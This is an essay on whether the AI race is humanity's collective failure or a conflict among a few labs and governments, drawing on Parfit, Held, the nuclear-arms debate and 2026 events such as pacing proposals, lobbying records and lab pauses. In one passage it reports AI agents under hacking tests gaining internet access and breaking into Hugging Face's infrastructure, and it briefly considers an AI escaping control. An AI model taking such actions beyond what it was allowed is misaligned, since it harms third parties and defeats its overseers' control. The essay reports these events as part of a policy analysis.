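This involves two people, each with his own aims, and one can check the result by asking each of them how he did. It does not refer to a collective agent, so Buchanan's objection does not apply to it. The labs fit the definition when L is 100.

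Parfit does not think this refutes the theory of self-interest, which covers only what is best for each person and not what will happen if everyone does it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, explains that of the theories Parfit compares, only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". Under common-sense morality, people should put their own children, friends and fellow citizens first. Parfit expects more of a morality than of a theory of self-interest because people are meant to be able to follow a morality together.

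This matters for AI because some of the people who race may not be selfish. Suppose each of two governments can either race, which makes its own citizens one point safer, or hold back, which makes the other country's citizens two points safer. If each puts its own citizens first, as most people think a government should, both race and both populations are one point safer. Each population would have been two points safer if both governments had held back, so by conscientiously putting their own people first, the governments protected them less well than they could have.

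Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects Parfit's demand that a plausible morality never be collectively self-defeating in this way. If Budolfson is right, the two governments may have done what morality required. Convincing officials that they are together defeating their own aims would then not be enough to show that either government should have acted differently on its own.

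On Parfit's account, a theory defeats itself only if the people who follow it end up worse off. In an AI race those people are the racers, so outsiders' losses do not count, however large. When L is 20, the labs pursue their interests and achieve them, so no theory has defeated itself, even though outsiders lose 216. Parfit's account can therefore support the claim that racers in a trap are defeating their own aims, but not the claim that humanity is defeating its own.

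### Strangers with a reason to organise

A group might also be at fault for failing to act. In a 1970 paper, the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible, and imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop him, but they do nothing. They have no leader, no common plan and no way of voting. Held argued that the collection is responsible anyway, because any reasonable person could see what they ought to do.

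In another of her cases, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. Since the right method isn't obvious, they may not be to blame for failing to use it, but they may be to blame for failing to organise into a group that could choose a method.

Schmid develops the idea in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, arguing that strangers can be blamed together if they had the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should have been doing together. He thinks this knowledge matters more to collective agency than organisation does, which conflicts with List and Pettit's approach. Schmid's view might make humanity a suitable target for blame, but only if people knew what to do about AI. Critics of the race disagree about whether to stop development, slow it down or build only tool AI, which makes the case more like the collapsed building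 than the subway carriage. The failure, if there is one, is that nobody has set up a body with the power to choose between these options.

The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps reaches a similar conclusion about climate change in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). She argues that people can form a "collectivity" without intending to, if they depend on each other to secure some fundamental interest. Her earlier *Individuals, society and the world* argues that most humans already belong to such a collectivity because climate change threatens their fundamental interests. In her view, they therefore have a duty to establish institutions that can make environmental decisions for all of them. Her argument does not require everyone to want the same thing, because she thinks collective decisions can be better than many separate ones even when interests partly conflict.

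The argument applies fairly well to AI if AI could kill everyone. People would then depend on each other for survival, whether they know it or not, because no individual or country could secure it alone. The argument applies less well to a race that threatens jobs, because a truck driver and the owner of an AI company don't depend on each other to protect the same interest.

Held's example is also hard to extend to all of humanity, because its passengers are few, share a carriage, and can each help immediately. A farmer in Ghana has no comparable way to restrain a laboratory in San Francisco, and may never have heard of it. A duty to organise must fall mainly on people who have some power to do so. Held and Cripps therefore support a narrower claim than the usual one. They support the claim that most people share an interest in surviving and that those who could have built an institution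 to protect it have not done so, which leaves only the racers to blame for racing.

### Did anyone steer the nuclear arms race?

Socialists in Britain and America argued about almost the same question in the early 1980s. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980), E. P. Thompson, a historian and leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, suggested that the nuclear arms race might no longer follow from anybody's plan and called the situation "the product of a messy inertia". The American and Soviet arsenals had grown from 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 to 14,200 in 1979, although each side had been able to deter the other for about twenty years.

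Thompson did not think arms companies' profits could explain this, because the Soviet Union had no profit motive and built weapons too. He pointed to scientists who promoted their own work and armed services that competed for money. Weapons research also followed decades-long plans that continued through good and bad periods of diplomacy. He called the result "exterminism", meaning the features of a society that push it towards the extermination of multitudes. He considered it "a human issue" rather than a "class issue".

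The literary critic Raymond Williams disagreed about the inertia. Marx had written that the steam mill gives you a society of industrial capitalists, and Thompson had asked what kind of society the factories of nuclear weapons give you. Williams, in *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, asked who gave us the factories. He accepted that much of the original physics had other purposes, but argued that turning it into a bomb, and the bomb into a missile system, took deliberate choices and a great deal of money from governments that knew what they wanted. They were already destroying cities from the air, and the bomb let them do so more completely.

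In *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence* (1982), the American Marxist writer Mike Davis thought that Thompson had described exterminism with hardly any exterminists. Davis argued that the United States was expanding its arsenal to protect its military interventions in the Third World. He also objected to treating the two powers as mirror images. Foreign armies had invaded Russia three times in the twentieth century but had never invaded the United States in that period, and he thought this difference helped to predict how each would behave. Thompson had argued that a conflict leading to mutual extermination could not be rational for either side. Davis replied that the two sides had incompatible interests and could still miscalculate and cause a disaster that neither wanted.

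In *Marxism and the Missiles* (1980), the British Marxist Chris Harman came closest to combining the two positions. He agreed that competition trapped the rulers of both blocs. He compared them to Marx's capitalist, who must keep expanding or go bankrupt but is "happy in his alienation" because he profits from it. American companies needed protection for factories and loans all over the world, and the Soviet rulers needed resources to keep up. These interests drew each side into a competition that it then could not safely leave. Harman recalled Lenin's argument that rival powers could divide the world by agreement only for a while, because some would grow faster than others and demand a larger share. Fearon later identified the same obstacle to peace between states whose relative power is changing.

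Thompson's view was more careful than the idea of a race with no one in charge suggests. He denied that the leaders intended an extermination, but wrote that it would be the direct result of "prior acts of policy". He was right that many separate decisions can lead to a disaster no one wants, and that the interests which start a race may not fully explain why it continues, since whole institutions come to depend on it. His critics were right that somebody made each of those decisions, usually for a reason, and that the reasons differed between Washington and Moscow.

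Later events fit the critics' view better than Thompson's. He expected a collision within two decades and feared that the direction was becoming irreversible. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the cruise missiles he had campaigned against, which showed that their leaders could still change course. The danger could still have been real, because an accident could have started a war before the agreement.

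### Whether a species built the steam engine

In 2002 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that the Earth had entered the Anthropocene, a geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet, and dated its start to James Watt's steam engine. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty took up the idea in his 2009 essay *The climate of history*, which appears in Eurozine. He argued that people unknowingly gained the power to alter the planet while they pursued freedom. He thought historians would have to think about humans as a species, as well as about rich and poor, to understand this. Unlike a crisis of capitalism, he wrote, climate change has "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged".

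*The geology of mankind?* (Malm and Hornborg, 2014) argues that humanity as a whole did not cause climate change. Only factory owners, a tiny minority even in Britain, could install steam engines, and nobody else voted for the change. By 2008 the advanced capitalist countries had 18.8% of the world's population but had produced 72.7% of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. In the early twenty-first century, the richest 7% of people caused half of all emissions, while the poorest 45% caused 7%.

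Population growth explains too little of the rise in emissions to make the whole species responsible. Between 1820 and 2010, the population grew by a factor of 6.6, while emissions grew by a factor of about 655. Some writers trace the fossil economy back to the early human mastery of fire. Malm and Hornborg accept that nobody could have burned coal without it, but consider this a trivial condition. They borrow a comparison from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, likening this account to explaining the success of Japanese fighter pilots by the evolution of thumbs.

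"The Geology of Mankind?" also rejects the claim that the rich will have no lifeboats in a climate crisis. Hurricane Katrina did not hit the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans equally, and rising seas threaten Bangladesh more than the Netherlands. The paper grants that the word "Anthropocene" could be useful, but only to polar bears and other animals that want to know which species is destroying their habitat.

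In *Whose anthropocene?*, Chakrabarty (2016) later revised part of his argument but kept its main point. He wrote that globalisation and global warming are connected but are not the same problem, and that many scholars were approaching global warming with ideas they had developed for globalisation. An account of who profited from coal can explain why people burned it, but not, by itself, what a warmer planet will do to them or how far wealth will protect anyone.

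Malm and Hornborg have the better case about causes. Their argument, like Aklin and Mildenberger's about climate policy, focuses on the people with something to gain. It applies even more clearly to AI, because far fewer people decide how fast to develop it than decide how much fuel to burn. Humanity arguably helped to build language models, since companies trained them on text that millions of people wrote. That text was necessary for the models, as the mastery of fire was for burning fossil fuels, but hardly any of the writers had a say in how it was used.

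Chakrabarty's point about consequences is stronger for AI than for the climate, at least in the worst case. Money can buy a sea wall or a house on higher ground, but it probably would not protect anyone from an AI that had escaped control and was trying to kill everyone. So a danger can threaten the whole species even if only a few people created it.

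## What companies and governments did when a common limit was proposed

Few people decide how fast AI develops, so it is possible to observe how they respond when someone proposes slowing them all down. Several times in 2026, employees, chief executives and outside researchers suggested ways to limit the speed of AI development, and companies and governments had to decide whether to support these proposals.

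### What each kind of lab should do

In the two-lab example, a lab acting alone will race if it gains from the race, is trapped in it, or does not trust its rival to pace itself. An enforceable limit on every lab should make these cases easier to tell apart.

| The lab's position | What it does on its own | What it does when offered an enforceable limit on every lab |
|---|---|---|
| It is trapped | Races | Supports the limit |
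| It would pace if its rival did, but does not trust the rival | Races until it can check what the rival is doing | Supports the limit, and may need only inspections |
| It gains when everyone races | Races | Opposes the limit or tries to weaken it |
| It had underestimated the danger and now knows better | Slows down | Supports the limit |

The last row assumes that the true danger makes pacing the better choice whatever a rival does. If the danger is smaller than that, a lab that corrects its mistake may then be trapped in the race. The labs' conduct can't show whether fast development would be good for most people, or whether humanity is an agent, because neither question depends on what labs want.

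A lab's public support for a limit is weak evidence that the lab wants one if the limit has no chance of becoming law. When L was 20, each lab lost 3.4 if both had to pace. Suppose that endorsing a limit earns a lab goodwill worth 0.5 among its customers and employees. The endorsement then benefits the lab overall as long as it raises the chance of the limit by less than about 15 percentage points, and it will hardly raise that chance at all if the government has already refused. A lab may also support a limit because the limit would hurt its rivals more.

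Barnett, who doubted that labs were trapped, proposed a test of this kind in 2025. He expected trapped labs to support measures to slow everyone down while racing as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no lab lobbying for slower progress internationally, and thought this suggested that the labs didn't want it. His test is fair to the labs, since it doesn't treat continued racing as hypocrisy. But one shouldn't expect trapped labs to ask for a ban. Shulman, arguing against Barnett, thought most AI company leaders who expected to build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing.

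### Asking for the means to slow down

By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for something like a common limit. Quartz (2026) reports that co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow or briefly pause frontier AI together.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

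The signatories supported research on a tool that could help slow AI development, but they did not ask for a limit. A lab that gained from racing could let its staff sign without giving anything up, because the tool would not slow anyone until someone used it.

The letter could still help labs that are willing to limit their pace but distrust each other, because each needs to know that the others also see a possible need for coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

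The signatures are better evidence of employees' views than of their companies' positions. Three of the most senior signatories worked at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later opposed a joint slowdown. Google DeepMind's leadership went further than the letter. Business Standard reports that Demis Hassabis, its chairman, proposed in July an industry body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

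### Pausing alone after an accident

Labs also slowed down without waiting for others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability gained internet access and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training a month later and moved resources to safety. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach a level of hacking ability that OpenAI classed as critical.

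OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The company says this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that at the end of that month OpenAI withdrew another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from a planned October launch after it failed internal safety tests.

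This case supports the view that racers misjudge the danger fairly well. OpenAI saw something it had not expected and slowed down without a public promise that its rivals would do the same. This also counts against the strongest version of the trap, in which a lab can't risk stopping even briefly while others continue. But the pauses were short, and Astra itself was on sale by early September.

OpenAI may also have had other reasons. A company whose software has broken into someone else's computers has to worry about lawsuits and regulators. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, later demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. If the prospect of such demands persuaded OpenAI to slow down, that was because harm to outsiders had started to hurt OpenAI too, as someone who sees the race as a conflict of interest would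 expect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped taking new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of computing power gives up less by postponing its own research.

In April, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's later proposals. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. In June, however, it released a model of the same class to everyone.

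Some individuals also slowed down in the only way they could, by resigning. In September Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the company and its rivals were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton had left Anthropic shortly before and accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety. Their departures show that some informed people would rather quit than take part in the race. They may also make the companies a little less cautious, since the people most afraid of the danger are no longer there to argue for restraint.

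### The September essay and the answers to it

In his September essay, Amodei went beyond the July letter by asking for limits as well as tools. He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators check its safety practices with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said that parts of the second would need government help for legal reasons.

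He expected coordination to let labs take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. A lab trapped in the race would say this, but so might a lab that expected no agreement.

His reasons fit the view that people correct their mistakes as evidence accumulates. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

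Other chief executives replied within a day or two. Altman had already talked to his staff about a voluntary pause that would be coordinated with rival labs. He agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that he said AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said the company did not have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to address safety. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his standards body.

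None of these replies named a speed that the company would accept, so evaluators, who can check whether a lab keeps its promises, had no limit to check against. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. By Barnett's test, these releases aren't evidence for or against the companies being trapped, since a trapped lab would also keep racing until a limit arrived.

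Martin says in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the labs seem to see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But labs in a trust game would say the same, and nobody outside a lab knows whether it would slow down if it were certain that its rival was doing so.

Zuckerberg disagreed with the others. According to Freedom Bunker, he told the labs to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. If he is right that each lab can choose to be careful, the labs are not trapped in a race. He may think the danger is smaller than Amodei does, or Meta may gain from the race. A company trying to catch up also has reason to fear any limit that would preserve its rivals' lead.

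### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the proposal because, he said, whoever won AI would win. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. That objection would be good if Amodei's resignation or Anthropic's closure would remove the danger, but a lab trapped in the race can answer that its rivals would continue, so it can remove only the risk it adds.

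Sacks had a more practical objection to government approval of new models. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Fear of China can also make a government feel trapped, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese labs learn from American models.

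On 29 September, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI met Trump at the White House and agreed to an Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast the companies develop AI. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

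A lab that gained from racing would gladly sign the Accord, because it might forestall stricter rules. A lab trapped in the race would also sign, because audits are better than nothing and might later help to enforce a limit. The Accord is therefore weak evidence about which kind of lab signed it. It is stronger evidence about the government, which had in one room several of the people who had just asked for a slowdown and settled for self-regulation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, had warned that outside audits would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies published firm commitments.

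### What the lobbying records contain

Barnett's test was about lobbying, and American companies must report how much they spend on it and which subjects they raise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying between July and September 2026.

| Company | Reported spending on federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | Some of the subjects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, responsible AI design |
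| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Export controls, children's online safety, electricity costs of data centres |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Oversight of AI safety, cybersecurity tests, copyright, antitrust protection for sharing information |

The lobbying subjects reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (Infobae and UA.News, 2026) do not include a limit on the speed of AI development. Meta spent more than any of these three companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts its lobbying spending for the same quarter at $5.9 million.

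OpenAI's interest in antitrust protection comes closest of these subjects to Barnett's test. A lab trapped in the race would want that protection so it could agree with its rivals to slow down, but a lab that wanted to run a cartel would want it too.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a subject's appearance in a lobbying filing does not show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision. However, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, describes the companies as trying to limit regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. His claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. The quarter ended 18 days after Amodei's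 essay, so most of this lobbying came before the labs' leaders had endorsed any limit on speed.

### The first proposals with numbers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if security and alignment had not improved enough by then. The company had also begun waiting 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on later models, except for safety work.

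Amodei then asked Congress to require more than this from every frontier lab. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposed law in detail. It would bar a much more capable new model from helping to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could block a lab from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a lab could pass only with matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not suggest where the thresholds should be.

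On Barnett's test, this is the strongest evidence that a leading lab wants a common limit. Anthropic does a little on its own and asks the government to require four to six times as much from everyone, as you would expect if it were afraid to go much further alone. It calls its own measures experiments, so it can drop them if nobody follows.

The delays are short, however. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, work that used to take a year takes six months, and a six-week delay extends that to seven and a half. UA.News also reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that some smaller research continued during the delay. In Gan's model, by contrast, the labs' ideal common rule stretched an 18-month takeoff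 to 69 months.

Some critics thought Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's share prospectus from late October already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft, so Amodei did not invent the safety reason in November. Outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to begin.

Amodei does not want a much larger slowdown. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. The first reason would disappear if every country paused, but the other two would not. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone.

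A lab can in fact be trapped with respect to a mild limit and in Deadlock with respect to a strict one. Take the two labs with L at 20, and the mild rule from the earlier example, which cut the chance of catastrophe to 5% and left a total prize of 128. Each lab would then get

0.95 × 64 − 0.05 × 20 = 59.8

compared with 52 if both race and 48.6 if both pace fully. The labs should support the mild rule and oppose full pacing, which would still be best for outsiders. Amodei's support for a speed limit is therefore good evidence that Anthropic wants some common restraint, but not that it wants as much as outsiders need.

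OpenAI's proposal contains fewer specific requirements that a lab could break. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would pass each successive threshold only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

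The company also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. It promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. They would help labs in a trust game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a rival could use them to decide how far it could safely get ahead.

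Congress had also become more likely to act. Democrats had won control of both houses from January 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), and many of them wanted stricter rules. Endorsing a limit was therefore a little riskier than in September for a lab that secretly opposed one, though Trump could still veto a bill.

### Whether the rules would protect the companies that propose them

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect something like regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In the subtitle of *Anthropic Armageddon*, the Washington Examiner says that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that labs rich enough to employ large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian lab Cohere, objected to a few powerful labs from one country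 agreeing on standards "behind an antitrust waiver".

Gomez is right about the September plan, under which the companies would have set the standards and the speed. The November plan gives more power to regulators, who could block Anthropic's own models. It would apply only to frontier companies, so smaller ones would avoid its costs, and states could pass stricter laws. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. SB 813, the Californian bill that AI Now criticised, would instead have used certificates to protect companies from civil claims. Anthropic would be unlikely to propose all these terms if it wanted rules only for its own protection.

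The proposed wait might even hurt the leading lab most. Anthropic applies its own 14-day wait to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same trigger, it would delay whichever lab was ahead, while the others used their less advanced models for research and caught up. A leading lab that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to support such a rule unless it expected to fall behind.

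The charge is stronger on enforcement. thezvi, who supports much of the plan, thinks a determined company could write risk reports that satisfied the law without revealing much. He adds that the labs have given outside evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. If companies can weaken a commitment they made voluntarily, they may be able to weaken a law too. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors whether or not they improved safety.

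Share sales give the companies another possible motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a listing days before its June call for a mechanism to slow down. Warning that a product is almost too powerful might attract investors, but it might also frighten them, and AI shares fell in the week after the September essay. OpenAI postponed its listing because of safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most raised in any listing so far.

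Anthropic has committed $518 billion to computing power over ten years and must pay for most of it even if it doesn't use it, which gives the company a financial reason to keep growing. But its seven founders have asked for special shares that would give them 50.1% of the votes, which the company describes as a way to protect its safety mission from shareholders. If the founders have that control, they can't easily blame shareholders for how fast the company moves.

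Investors' reactions suggest that suppliers have more to lose from a slowdown than labs do. Nvidia's shares fell by 9.3% and those of AMD, another chipmaker, by 17.3% in a sell-off after the Democrats' victory. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) attributes the sell-off partly to fears of slower AI development. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei asked for a speed limit, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought that a common limit would not harm Anthropic, would hurt its rivals more, or would never pass Congress. Anthropic's shares had been volatile since the listing, so one morning's price is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

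### A limit that would tell the labs apart

Barnett's observation from 2025 no longer holds for Anthropic, whose chief executive has asked for a law that would slow every American frontier lab, including his own. That request makes it hard to argue that Anthropic opposes all common limits or that its leaders are unaware of the danger, though they could still be overconfident about their ability to manage it. OpenAI's behaviour best fits a lack of trust, since it has paused by itself and complains mainly that it can't see what others are doing. Meta under Zuckerberg looks more like a company that expects to gain from an unrestricted race or doubts the danger.

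Google's position is harder to determine. Hassabis supports a body that could coordinate a slowdown, yet Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company trapped in the race would do both, and so would one that considered the body a harmless idea. The American government has refused a limit on its own companies, but nobody has offered it a verified limit that also bound China, so its refusal doesn't show whether it would accept one.

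Nobody offered the labs a specific, enforceable limit that they had to accept or refuse. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project came close on 18 November with *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes that labs regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. A rule would cap the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, a lab cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year, which they consider too short to prevent a disaster unless governments used it to agree on something more lasting.

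A capped lab could sell much of the computing power it no longer used for research, so it could not easily argue that the limit would ruin its business. A lab trapped in the race by its competitors should accept a cap that binds everyone. Labs that keep racing only because they distrust each other might begin to slow down once they could see each other's audited figures. A lab that gains from the race has reason to accept the audits but resist the cap, or to argue that much of its capabilities research is really safety work.

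## What the description does to blame and to policy

A lab that resists a limit on its research can claim it has no real choice, because a less careful lab would take its place if it stopped. People who think of the race as humanity's failure may find this easy to accept, since they have already spread the responsibility over eight billion people. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the related complaint that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny makes it a more urgent question than how to hold companies accountable.

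The description also affects what people ask governments to do. Someone who thinks the labs are trapped in a race will want a rule that binds them all, while someone who thinks the labs profit at other people's expense may want to take them to court.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

This excuse needs four premises:

1. If the lab stopped, another would build the same thing about as soon.
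2. The other lab would be more careless, or would use the technology for worse ends.
3. The lab's own efforts do not make its rivals faster or more reckless.
4. A lab is responsible only for the difference it makes to the outcome.

The first and third premises are hard to reconcile if rivals learn from the leader. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Researchers had discussed the idea for years, so somebody would probably have built such a model eventually without o1, but it is much less clear that DeepSeek would have had one by January 2025.

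The second premise can be true and still not justify joining the race. Suppose that a careless lab with no competitors would build AGI with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a careful lab could build it with a 10% chance. If the careful lab joins and is certain to win, it lowers the risk by five points. But suppose it has only an even chance of winning, and the competition makes the careless lab cut corners until its own risk is 25%. The overall risk is then

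0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%

which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. It would have made the world safer only if the competition had kept its rival's risk below 20%. Anthropic's founders faced a choice of this kind. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. Their company may well be the more careful of the two, but it also gave OpenAI a strong competitor.

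Philosophers disagree about the fourth premise. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener man will take the job and do more harm. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to prevent others from doing. Parfit saw another difficulty. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither changed the outcome, yet together they killed him. Labs are in much the same position if each says the others would have built a dangerous AI anyway.

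The excuse that someone else would have done the same work is stronger for some people than for others. It helps a junior engineer with ordinary skills, whose employer could find someone similar within weeks. It helps the founder of a leading lab much less, because she attracts money and talented people that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. The excuse also covers only what a replacement would have done, so an engineer who hides a failed safety test can't use it unless the next engineer would have hidden it too.

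The excuse also gives no support to a lab that lobbies against a common rule, since the rule would stop its rivals too.

### What blame can change

Even if some people in the race deserve blame, blaming them may achieve little. If public anger forced a chief executive to resign, the board would appoint a successor who faced the same investors and competitors. Alexander makes this point about a sweatshop owner who would go bankrupt if he alone raised wages. On this view, critics should focus on changing the incentives.

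But a bad reputation is itself an incentive, since a company can lose customers and recruits over it. In the two-lab example with L at 20, a lab gains about 33 by racing, whatever its rival does, so blame would have to take away more than that to make it pace alone. Yet it gains only 3.4 when both labs race instead of both pacing. If it lost slightly more than 3.4 in goodwill by opposing an enforceable limit, about a tenth of the loss needed to stop it from racing, it would do better to accept the limit.

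Other numbers would change that ratio, but in general a lab loses ground to its rival if it slows down alone, and not if a common rule slows them both. Public pressure should therefore have more effect when a legislature is considering a specific limit than when a lab releases another model.

### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

Words can change how people play a game even when the payoffs stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played it under a name that in English was the Community Game, and the other half under one that was the Wall Street Game. Among the students, roughly two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game and roughly one third in that of the Wall Street Game. Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street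 Game Teaching Note* (2024), written for law students, adds that most Wall Street players finished with fewer points.

In the experiment, people who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, also predicted how each would behave. Their predictions failed to distinguish the players who cooperated from those who didn't, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. This is a small reason to doubt that putting people of good character in charge would make the AI race safe.

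Players give up points by cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, so those who cooperated presumably also cared about something else, such as treating their partner fairly. For them, the game's name may have been a clue to what their partner would do. Such a clue could matter to labs in a trust game. When L is 400, a lab should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 39% likely to pace. It would pace if it expected its rival to behave like the students in the Community Game, and race if it expected its rival to behave like those in the Wall Street Game. When L is 100, the name should make no difference to a lab that cares only about its own payoff, because racing gains it more than 25 whether its rival paces or races.

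The effect is probably weaker for companies and governments. They have more at stake than students do, can take months to decide, and hear several competing descriptions of their situation instead of one from an experimenter. But they often know little about what their rivals intend, which is when a description is most useful as a clue. The experiment makes it plausible that calling AI development a race reduces cooperation, but it doesn't show how much difference a president's speech might make.

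Voters already seem fairly cooperative. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries that measured support for different features of AI regulation. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The experiment didn't test different accounts of why countries need these rules, so it doesn't show whether hearing about a race with China would change anyone's mind.

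### How talk of a race can help to create one

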